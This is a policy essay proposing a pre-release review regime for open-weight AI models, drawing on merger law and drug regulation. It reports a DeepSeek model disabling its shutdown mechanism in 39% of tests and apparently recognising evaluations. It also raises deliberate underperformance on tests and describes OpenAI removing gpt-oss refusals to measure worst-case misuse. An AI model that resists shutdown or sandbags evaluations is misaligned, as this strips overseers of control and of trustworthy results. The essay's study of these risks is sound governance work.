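The record seems to have improved since then. A much later study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces merger law together with the Justice Department, concluded that most divestitures establish a viable competitor. By then the agencies could often settle, before a merger closed, what the company had to sell, which probably helped.

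### How the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies to notify both agencies before they complete a merger above a certain size. Mondaq's *US Obtains Largest Penalty For Evading HSR Premerger Notification Requirements* puts the current threshold at $133.9 million and describes the procedure. The companies file and then wait at least 30 days. If the agencies want more information, they issue a "second request", which keeps the merger on hold. An agency that objects to the merger has to ask a court to block it.

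If the agencies do nothing, the companies may merge when the waiting period ends. That default is tolerable partly because the agencies can still sue later. The default also leaves the government with the burden of persuading a judge that the merger is harmful.

Difficult reviews often take much longer than 30 days, and companies commonly sign agreements that give the agencies more time. In July 2026 the Justice Department introduced a new model for these agreements, meant to focus investigators on the key issues early, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*.

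Companies that fail to file for merger review or close a deal too early face penalties of up to $53,088 a day, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026). They can also break the law before closing. Demetriou's *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty* describes oil companies that coordinated business decisions and gained access to sensitive information before they were free to combine, which the FTC counted as 94 days of violation.

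A case from July 2026 shows how companies try to avoid filing. In 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart-valve treatment on patients. It paid the seller, Genesis MedTech, $115 million and agreed to up to $2.5 million in later payments, which kept the price just under that year's filing threshold of $119.5 million. Edwards also invested $25 million in Genesis. The agencies alleged that this investment was part of the price, and that Edwards wanted to avoid a review because it was negotiating to buy JC Medical's only competitor, JenaValve.

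Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, the largest penalty so far for failing to file. For five years, Edwards must also notify the FTC before any further purchase in the same field. The agencies discovered the arrangement only because they were investigating the JenaValve deal, which the FTC successfully challenged.

The violation lasted nearly two years, so the maximum penalty was roughly $38 million for each company. At the same daily rate, an AI developer that skipped a 30-day wait and was penalized only for those 30 days would owe about $1.6 million. That would hardly matter to the developer in the earlier example, whose release was worth $2 billion.

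Companies do file for mergers worth billions, probably because they risk more than the daily penalty for failing to file. A court can stop the merger or break it up afterwards, and few buyers want to spend billions on a company they may have to sell. A regulator cannot undo a release of weights, so a penalty borrowed from merger law would have to be far larger to have a similar effect.

A daily penalty for publishing weights unlawfully would also need an end date. It could run from the day of publication until the developer had filed for review and the reviewers had finished. This would give the developer a reason to cooperate, and the reviewers' findings could then help others prepare for misuse.

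Advance review depends on what the filing discloses. The National Law Review's *Analyzing Whether an HSR Filing Is Necessary* reports that the largest HSR penalty was for allegedly withholding documents or information from a filing. AI developers would also be tempted to leave out bad test results, and a reviewer would find it hard to notice that one was missing. So the penalty for an incomplete filing should probably be close to the penalty for not filing at all.

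### What happened when smaller mergers no longer had to be filed

In 2000 Congress raised the minimum merger size for filing from $15 million to $50 million, starting in 2001 and adjusted over time. It also dropped a test based on the percentage of shares acquired, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that small mergers are exempt because they are unlikely to harm competition much, and exempting them avoids cost and delay.

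The change removed only the duty to file in advance. Harmful mergers remained illegal, and the agencies could still investigate and sue. The change is therefore a useful test of what happens when a regulator stops requiring advance notice and relies on later enforcement.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in the affected group with the change in a group the new rule left alone, which helps rule out a general rise in mergers as the explanation. He attributes effectively all of the increase to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

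More mergers between competitors need not mean more harm, since some lower costs or save a failing business. In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) criticizes the study for measuring mergers and enforcement without showing what happened to competition.

Research on American dialysis clinics partly answers him. Patients need dialysis several times a week and can't travel far for it, so a small merger can leave a town with a single provider. Microeconomic Insights reports that dialysis mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced roughly $2 billion in benefits.

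That ratio is impressive, but dialysis suits filing unusually well because its markets are so small and local. The same duty might achieve little among software companies that compete nationwide, for example. There is some evidence of the same pattern outside the United States. Several countries later relaxed their own filing rules, and many of them show signs of similar consolidation, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023).

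For open-weight models, a developer's revenue or the computing power used in training could determine which releases need review, as deal size does for mergers. Both are easy to measure, but neither directly measures danger. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous yet fall below a computing threshold, just as the purchase of a dialysis clinic can harm competition yet fall below a merger threshold. A rule could cover such models by adding a test based on what they can do, but this would lead to more argument about which models it covers.

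Some developers would probably also respond to the threshold by training models to stay just below it, which is harmless if the models really are less dangerous. But a developer might copy Edwards and split a release in two, publishing a modest model first and then a file of changes to its weights that makes it much more capable. HSR disregards devices meant to avoid a filing and applies to the substance of the transaction, and a rule for weights would need a similar provision.

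Exempt models would be easier to find than exempt mergers, because developers usually publish weights to attract users. But an enforcer could know that a model exists without knowing whether it is dangerous. If nobody tests exempt models, later liability for them may have as little practical effect as antitrust law had on small mergers. ProMarket notes that the FTC ordered large technology companies to disclose past deals they had not been required to report. An AI regulator could likewise examine a sample of exempt models each year to check whether its threshold was set at the right level.

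### A medicine that killed more than 100 people

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had already taken safely as a tablet. The company's chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The law did not require safety studies, and selling a toxic drug was not illegal (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

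The drug Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people within about two months. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports 105 deaths, 71 of them adults.

The government could prosecute only because of the product's name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the charge was misbranding. The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, an official court notice, records Massengill's guilty plea and a fine of $16,800. In a second case, also in the library's collection, Massengill pleaded guilty again and paid $9,300. The fines totaled $26,100, about $250 for each death. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* describes this as the maximum the law allowed.

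Victims' families did better in the civil courts, where they had collected more than $150,000 by October 1938, according to TIME's *Massengill Pays*. But larger fines or damages would not necessarily have prevented the deaths, because the company did not know its product was poisonous and so had no particular reason to expect a penalty. A duty to test the drug and show somebody the results would have addressed that ignorance directly.

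The recall was thorough. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They examined thousands of order slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom would not say where his stock had gone until Texas authorities jailed him. They recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons the company had made, or about 98%, but patients had drunk the rest.

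Finding 98% of the copies of a model would achieve far less, because anyone who still had one could replace all the rest.

The search also showed that harm can be hard to count afterward. Some doctors seem to have hidden deaths for fear of blame. One in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his five patients had died, when four had. Inspectors learned the truth by asking around town and recognizing the distinctive symptoms. Misuse of a downloaded model may leave no comparable trace.

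### When the reviewer says nothing

The disaster hastened passage of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company with a new drug now had to send the FDA evidence of its safety before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a set period, the company could go ahead.

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Germany, Britain and elsewhere, nearly exposed the weakness of that default. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. She had to do so each time before the review period ran out. Ballentine credits the 1938 law with preventing a worse tragedy than the elixir, which seems fair, but a slower or less stubborn reviewer might have let the drug through by not answering.

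In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug and to show that the drug was effective as well as safe. From then on, if the FDA did not respond to an application, the drug stayed off the market.

When a regulator has too few reviewers, treating its silence as permission lets through products it has not examined, while treating its silence as refusal delays good products, which hurts companies and their customers. The case for requiring explicit approval is stronger for open weights than for mergers, because agencies can still challenge a merger later but cannot recall released weights. But a regulator with no deadline can block a release without ever defending a refusal.

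### What waiting for approval costs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attack on the 1962 law in 1973. He used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and found that the actual number was far lower. He also found little sign that the law had kept out many useless drugs that would otherwise have sold well, and concluded that it had cost patients more than it had saved them.

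Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. They also argued that the thalidomide disaster would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and that the easier discoveries may already have been made. Later comparisons found a smaller decline in Britain, where regulation was looser. The law therefore probably caused some, but not all, of the fall that Peltzman blamed on it.

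Peltzman's result is also an uncertain guide to AI because the 1962 law changed two things at once. It reversed the default, so that a drug needed approval before it could be sold, and it required companies to prove that their drugs worked through trials that can take years. Peltzman's figures cannot separate the innovation lost to the approval requirement from the innovation lost to the trials. A reviewer of AI models could require approval before weights are released without requiring proof that the model is useful, so the delay might be weeks.

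Evidence on faster review is more relevant. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency has worked towards target dates for its reviews, which have become much quicker. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the benefit to patients of getting drugs sooner outweighed any added harm from unsafe ones. That supports paying for enough reviewers, and fees from AI developers could fund reviewers for models awaiting release. Fees give the reviewer a financial tie to the industry, but an industry body would have that tie anyway.

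The target dates may have made reviews less thorough. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, such as a withdrawal or a serious new warning. The FDA disputed their analysis. If they were right, reviewers under pressure to decide on time missed problems they would have caught with a few more weeks. That pressure would ease with more staff and grow if deadlines were tightened without them.

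A regulator that approves a drug too quickly can still add a warning or take it off sale, which protects patients who have not yet taken it. Reviewers of open-weight models could not recall the weights after release, so they would have more reason than the FDA to miss a deadline when the evidence is incomplete.

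## How a pre-release review of weights would work, step by step

Suppose a developer finishes training a language model on 1 March and wants to publish the weights on 1 May. It belongs to an industry body that forbids its members from publishing certain models without clearance. The body has to decide which models developers must file, what a filing contains, who tests the weights, how long the testers have and which decisions they can make.

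### What triggers a filing

As with mergers, a trigger based on size alone would miss some dangerous cases, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. The body could therefore use a rough trigger followed by a quick test. Any developer that trained a model above a computing threshold, or heavily on biological data, would send a short notice when training ended, with the model's scores on a few standard tests. The body would then have a few days to ask for a full filing. In the example, the notice arrives on 1 March, when the developer still has the only copy of the weights.

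This fails if the developer runs the standard tests badly or leaves out worrying scores, so the body needs the right to repeat the tests. It can also miss people who start from somebody else's published model. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss. It notes that OpenAI's assumptions about attackers left out, for example, a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result. Such a start-up may mean no harm and may not know about the filing rule. The trigger should cover anyone who greatly increases a public model's abilities in a dangerous field, though the body would probably learn of many such releases only afterwards.

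### What the developer files

The most important item is the weights, in exactly the form the developer will publish. The body would record a cryptographic hash of the weights and compare it with the hash of the published version. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Developers do not always test the exact file they release. When OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, it tested a near-final version with similar capabilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). That is reasonable in a research paper, but a review that allowed it would let a developer submit one model and release a more capable one. Restarting the whole review after every small fix might discourage developers from fixing faults, so reviewers could instead repeat a few tests on the changed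 file.

The filing must also include a safety case and all the developer's test results, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. *Beyond the Binary* describes a safety case as a structured argument that uses precise claims and evidence to show that a system meets a defined safety standard. For open weights, one claim might be that a skilled group with $5 million could not retrain the model to give a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen, which is precise enough for reviewers to test. But a developer that writes its own claims will tend to choose the ones it can prove, so the body should decide which attackers and harms every safety case must cover.

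The developer would also file its licence and release plan. The licence may give the developer grounds to tell hosting firms to drop the model. The plan should list every version the developer intends to publish, including smaller ones and any without refusal training, because clearing the safest version would offer little protection if a riskier one followed a week later.

The body could base its form on existing documents. The UK AI Security Institute has written a sample checklist of questions about how a developer manages the risks of an open-weight release. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) includes independent assessments and incident-reporting deadlines based on severity. But a very long form would do harm if reviewers spent their month reading documents instead of running the model.

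### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Users of open weights can strip out safeguards, so reviewers have to turn off any filters that run on the developer's servers, undo the model's refusal training, and retrain it as a hostile user might.

A reviewer who tests only the normal version of a model can greatly underestimate how much it could help an attacker. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the normal version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and tried to improve the model's knowledge of biology, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

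The UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of worst-case testing a crucial step for open-weight releases. An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot measure what retraining would do.

It is less clear who should do the retraining. The developer has the hardware and knows the model best, and OpenAI used its own most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. But a developer that wants to publish has little reason to attack its own model as hard as it can. An outside laboratory would be more independent, but if it needed its own copy of the weights, a leak would amount to an unapproved release. METR's sample framework lists protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption and limits on unmonitored staff access. It is probably safest for the body's testers to work on the developer's servers, using their own data and plan of attack.

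### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study from August 2025 seems to be the first full public example of such a test. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do much more training on the model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

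The researchers rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then tried to make one version as capable as possible in biology, using specialist material and practice with a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking exercises. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought extra training was unlikely to bring the model close to the company's threshold.

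They mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. If the retrained model was no more capable than o3, it should be below the threshold too. They also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of retraining | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
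| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on outside tests | Worse on the hacking exercises |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Compared with people | Worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human baseline, but it could not complete any simulated network attack without hints |

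Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models. The cyber version mostly failed because it handled long tasks badly, for example by wasting time on slow commands, and more training in hacking did little to fix this. Repeated attempts might help an attacker more. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

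The study may have underestimated what a real attacker could do. Its training sets were fairly small, its software tools were basic, and the researchers did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. They also did not retrain the rival open models, which makes those models look weaker than an attacker could make them. That omission exaggerates the risk gpt-oss added, so it does not undermine the decision to release.

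The comparison model, o3, was also closer to the limit than it may sound. OpenAI had recently begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued, so their result is weak evidence about models released since.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It added training material and a new test on faulty laboratory procedures, and tried stronger software around the model. METR had pressed for more work on laboratory procedures because the test on them was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

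METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The more important disagreement is about the threshold for calling a model High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally for biology and chemistry before the tests but would not share them or its reasons for them. An outside reviewer who doesn't know the threshold can improve a test but can't tell which result should stop the release.

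OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the study, and it did. An industry body would need to set the thresholds before testing starts and be free to publish its findings without the developer's consent.

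### Dangers that tests miss

Even a good review covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. The gpt-oss study looked closely at two fields, and a model unusually good at manipulating people would have passed it. Reviewers can set aside time for open-ended testing for other dangers, though they would find it harder to defend blocking a release over a danger that no rule had mentioned.

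A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group with roots at Tsinghua University, ran 34 checks on DeepSeek's models through the public service, without money or private access from the company. According to UA.News' *测试发现 DeepSeek 模型安全防护存在漏洞*, one model was warned that it was about to be shut down, and in 39% of tests it disabled the program meant to stop it. When Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Fangcun warned that the model had probably often recognised the tests, so its behaviour in normal use might differ. etnet's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026) reports that the model did better than DeepSeek's earlier systems on several tests. That improvement might partly reflect better recognition of tests.

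This is less of a problem for tests of capability. If a model gives the right answer to a hard biology question, it can give that answer to an attacker, whether or not it recognised the test. Reviewers would still have to worry about a model that deliberately answered badly. Retraining the model on similar tasks should make this less likely, because the training rewards its best answers, but reviewers could not rule it out.

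Tests also go out of date. OpenAI reports that its recent models do so well on its older set of forbidden requests that the set no longer measures progress. During the gpt-oss review, the company had to update its virology test and found that an earlier version of its main test on laboratory procedures had overestimated performance. For the new test, experts wrote up procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. OpenAI kept 52 of these, and 12 scientists with doctorates answered the questions to set a human baseline. A review body could hardly do all this after receiving a filing, so it needs a stock of unused tests.

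Shared tests would make filings easier to compare. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of risk definitions and tests developed with Microsoft and other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Developers can train models on public tests, so the body would also need private ones. It should also not let Nvidia choose the tests, because Nvidia releases open-weight models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

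A model that passes a sound test may still become more useful to attackers later. Wallace and colleagues mention that better software around a model and further training on filtered material could improve its performance. Reviewers should therefore require a margin between the model's worst-case score and the threshold.

### Thirty days, and what silence means

The hypothetical developer sends its full filing on 1 April, which gives the reviewers 30 days, or about 21 business days. Merger law and some government schemes for AI use the same initial period. If carrying out the reviewers' recommendations took the full 14 business days that OpenAI allowed, about seven would remain for reading the filing, running the first tests and reaching a decision. Fangcun's checks took about three weeks without any retraining.

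Thirty days may be enough to check worst-case tests that the developer has already run, but it is probably too short to run them from scratch. The body could gain time by putting its testers to work when it receives the March notice, before the full filing arrives. It should also start the 30 days only when the filing is complete, and be able to extend them once if it gives written reasons. Even with a long review, attackers would have more time than the reviewers, because they can keep working on a published model for years.

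The rules must also settle what happens if the reviewers have not answered by 1 May. Under merger law, a deal can go ahead if the regulator misses its deadline, whereas since 1962 a new drug has had to wait for explicit approval. Reviews with puzzling results are the most likely to run late, so approval by default would allow the release of the models that most need further review. A developer could also exploit approval by default by answering the reviewers' questions slowly.

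If a reviewer's silence counts as refusal, the reviewer can block a release simply by not responding. This risk is especially high in an industry body, because members that sell access to closed models gain when a free competitor has to wait.

For a model that might be dangerous, refusal is still the better default, at least for a while. In the earlier hypothetical review, finishing the tests is worth about $0.45 billion and each month of delay costs $0.2 billion, which justifies waiting a little over two extra months. To prevent an endless wait, a missed deadline could send the case to the supervising agency, which would have to decide within, say, another 30 days. For a model clearly weaker than those already public, a missed deadline could count as approval, since refusal would achieve very little.

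### DeepSeek's three levels

In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a policy that also becomes stricter as models become more capable. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the summary that DeepSeek published. The policy compares each model with the strongest open-weight model and with the most capable models in the world.

| Level | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
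|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the world frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or beyond the world frontier | No publication unless a red-line analysis shows, and DeepSeek records internally, an adequate margin of safety |

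A red line here is a limit on acceptable risk. A Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, lists the four areas the policy covers: cybercrime, chemical or biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It quotes DeepSeek as saying it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still developing.

Much of this would suit an industry body. The model is tested without guardrails because users can remove them, and at L3 the weights stay private unless somebody makes the case for publishing them. The review also requires a margin because attackers may improve on the reviewers' methods.

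But DeepSeek does both the analysis and the approval itself, and it only has to record the L3 margin internally, so outsiders may never see the evidence behind a release. The company had already tested its models for frontier risks by September 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025), but Chinese developers did not publish such results at the time. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models (about 31) from nine leading Chinese companies.

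Developers that assess their own models can also reach very different decisions. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard existed for comparing their risks.

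The L1 rule would be flawed even with an independent reviewer, because it compares a model only with what is already public. If another company published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without the analysis that L2 requires. Small advances can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warn. An industry body should therefore combine the comparison with a fixed limit for each type of harm.

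### Decisions between yes and no

Suppose the reviewers find in April that a retrained copy of the developer's model is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. They could refuse the release, but less drastic decisions may preserve more of the release's benefits.

The reviewing body could allow only hosted access. The developer could then still withdraw the model, but the public would lose the research and private use that open weights allow. The developer would also have to keep the weights secure for as long as the restriction lasted, because a theft would have the same effect as publication.

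Under staged access, the hosted service is a trial that may end in publication of the weights. The next stage might let vetted researchers retrain the model on the developer's servers. Giving them the file would be riskier because it could leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. The body should decide in advance which findings would block the next stage. Otherwise the weights will probably be released on schedule whatever the trial reveals.

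In this case, the body could instead tell software owners about the flaws the model found and delay publication while the owners fix them. It should set a date to reconsider the decision. Defences against biological risks take longer to build, so the developer may reasonably regard a delay for those risks as a refusal.

The developer might also offer a weaker version. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Bulgarian report. A smaller model usually has less dangerous knowledge, but more people can run it. How well filtering the training data works depends on how thorough it is. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without those cuts, and found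 similar scores in biology and general subjects. The much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked, but it requires a new training run. Reviewers should therefore put any weaker version through its own worst-case test before they clear it.

### Reconsideration and appeal

If the body refuses the release, it should give the developer written reasons, with any details that would help an attacker in a confidential section. The developer could then ask for reconsideration on the grounds that a test was faulty, or submit a changed model. If that failed, the developer could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a court, as FINRA's members can.

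The weights have to stay private throughout the appeal. If an appeal suspended the refusal, the developer could publish immediately and leave the court nothing to decide. But if a developer wins only after a year, newer models may have made its own worthless, so appeals need short deadlines and judges with access to technical advice. Employees of competing developers should have no part in appeals.

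A developer has no reason to appeal a mistaken clearance, so the supervising agency could have a few days between clearance and publication to object. This would matter most when the agency knows of a threat that it could not share with the industry body.

A refusal can also become outdated within months if somebody publishes a comparable model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still reviewing gpt-oss, and they strengthened OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities of open models. The body should reconsider a refusal whenever a comparable model comes out, but it should not clear the refused model automatically, because that model might be easier to retrain or might run on cheaper hardware.

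## Who now reviews open-weight models before release

As of December 2026, developers mostly review their own open-weight models before release, as DeepSeek does under its policy. The US government offers voluntary testing but reportedly excluded open-weight models from it. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to notify it, but they don't have to wait for permission. China checks chatbots and similar services before the public can use them, but its rules do not clearly cover a developer that only uploads a model's weights.

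### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal programme is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners use the early access to strengthen their defences.

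The order gives the government no power to stop a release, and it expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed the signing in May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final order allowed 30 days.

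The order does not mention open weights, and its sequence of access, first for the government, then for trusted partners and then for everyone else, suits a hosted model better. An open-weight developer could follow the same sequence by first letting partners use the model on its servers, but the order does not call for this. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful for making a pathogen but ordinary at hacking might never count as covered.

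The agencies finished the detailed framework at the start of August, according to a White House official who did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that officials went through it with technology companies on 4 August, and that three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption also covered Chinese models. Around the same time, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its own process.

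About a week later the White House seemed to change its mind. A White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (凤凰网科技, a Chinese news site, 2026) both relay WIRED's report.

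The reason was partly commercial. The exemption was meant to help open models, but officials feared that if only closed models could earn the government's approval, businesses would avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would then have less reason to build them. The same officials conceded that up to 30 days of testing might also hold the technology back.

The White House still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, developers of open-weight models cannot look up whether their models are covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the extension took effect.

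*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. The suspension of Fable 5 makes that threat credible for an American company with a hosted model. The threat is much weaker against a company that has already published its weights, and weaker still if that company is in Beijing.

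### The September accord

In September 2026 six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to self-police. They met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA (2026), each company promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December. Each is also to announce by that date a process for controls that keep its models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

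None of these milestones mentions publishing weights. The controls concern what a company's own models do, but the main worry about open weights is what other people will do with them. An auditor might still look at a planned release, but the company hires the auditor, and the milestones give the auditor no power to block it.

The accord could help if a company chose to include a lock on uploads among its internal controls. Microsoft apparently had no such lock when its researchers published WizardLM-2. The accord would not affect Moonshot or DeepSeek, which are not among the six companies.

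### Proposals for a body that could refuse a release

A binding review would probably need an act of Congress. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, and Google's plan adopted FINRA's structure, according to Thomas. Hassabis's essay followed in July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recounts that three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing the plan Bessent had helped develop.

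Anthropic's plan would give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's plan is milder because its evaluator could not block a deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who decides | Could it stop a release? | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Not at first; later, frontier models must pass to be deployed in the US | Same rules as closed models, whatever the country |
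| Bessent plan | A FINRA-style regulator reporting to the SEC | No text published | No text published |
| Google's plan | A FINRA-style body | Models must meet its standards before deployment, but the plan leaves enforcement open | Foreign models covered |
| Thomas | An SRO for frontier developers and a federal agency above it | Yes, models must pass safety tests to be deployed | The agency sets the rules, which bind companies that deploy the models |
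| Anthropic's plan | The government, after independent tests | Yes | Same tests as closed models, if capable enough |
| Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluators | Only for companies that accept the bargain | Regular releases in return for antitrust protection |

The scope of several of these plans depends on what "deployed" means. For a hosted model, release and deployment are the same event. But a Chinese developer that uploads weights to a website may not be deploying anything in the United States, whereas an American company that later runs the model clearly is. If the rule applied only to the American company, the weights would be public before anyone had to pass a test. To avoid this, Hassabis's standards body would have to treat publishing the weights as deployment, at least for developers it could reach.

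Thomas accepts that his rules would often apply after publication. He would keep foreign developers out of the SRO, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. American companies that deploy foreign open models would instead be responsible for compliance, and a registry would list the models these companies may use. He expects this to work better for businesses than for individuals, but thinks businesses account for most use and much of the risk.

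That may be right about careless use, but it is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, since an attacker can run the model on a private machine. By contrast, under his design any American developer that maintained a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would be an SRO member, so the SRO could test the model while its weights were still private.

Anthropic's plan also has a gap. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A company that gives its models away, earns $100 million and spends $800 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous its next model was. A revenue test reasonably spares small businesses from paperwork, but for open weights it can exempt the wrong company, because giving the model away keeps revenue down.

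Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want wider coverage than that. In July he called for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*. He also rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, arguing that those planning attacks are rarely legitimate American companies.

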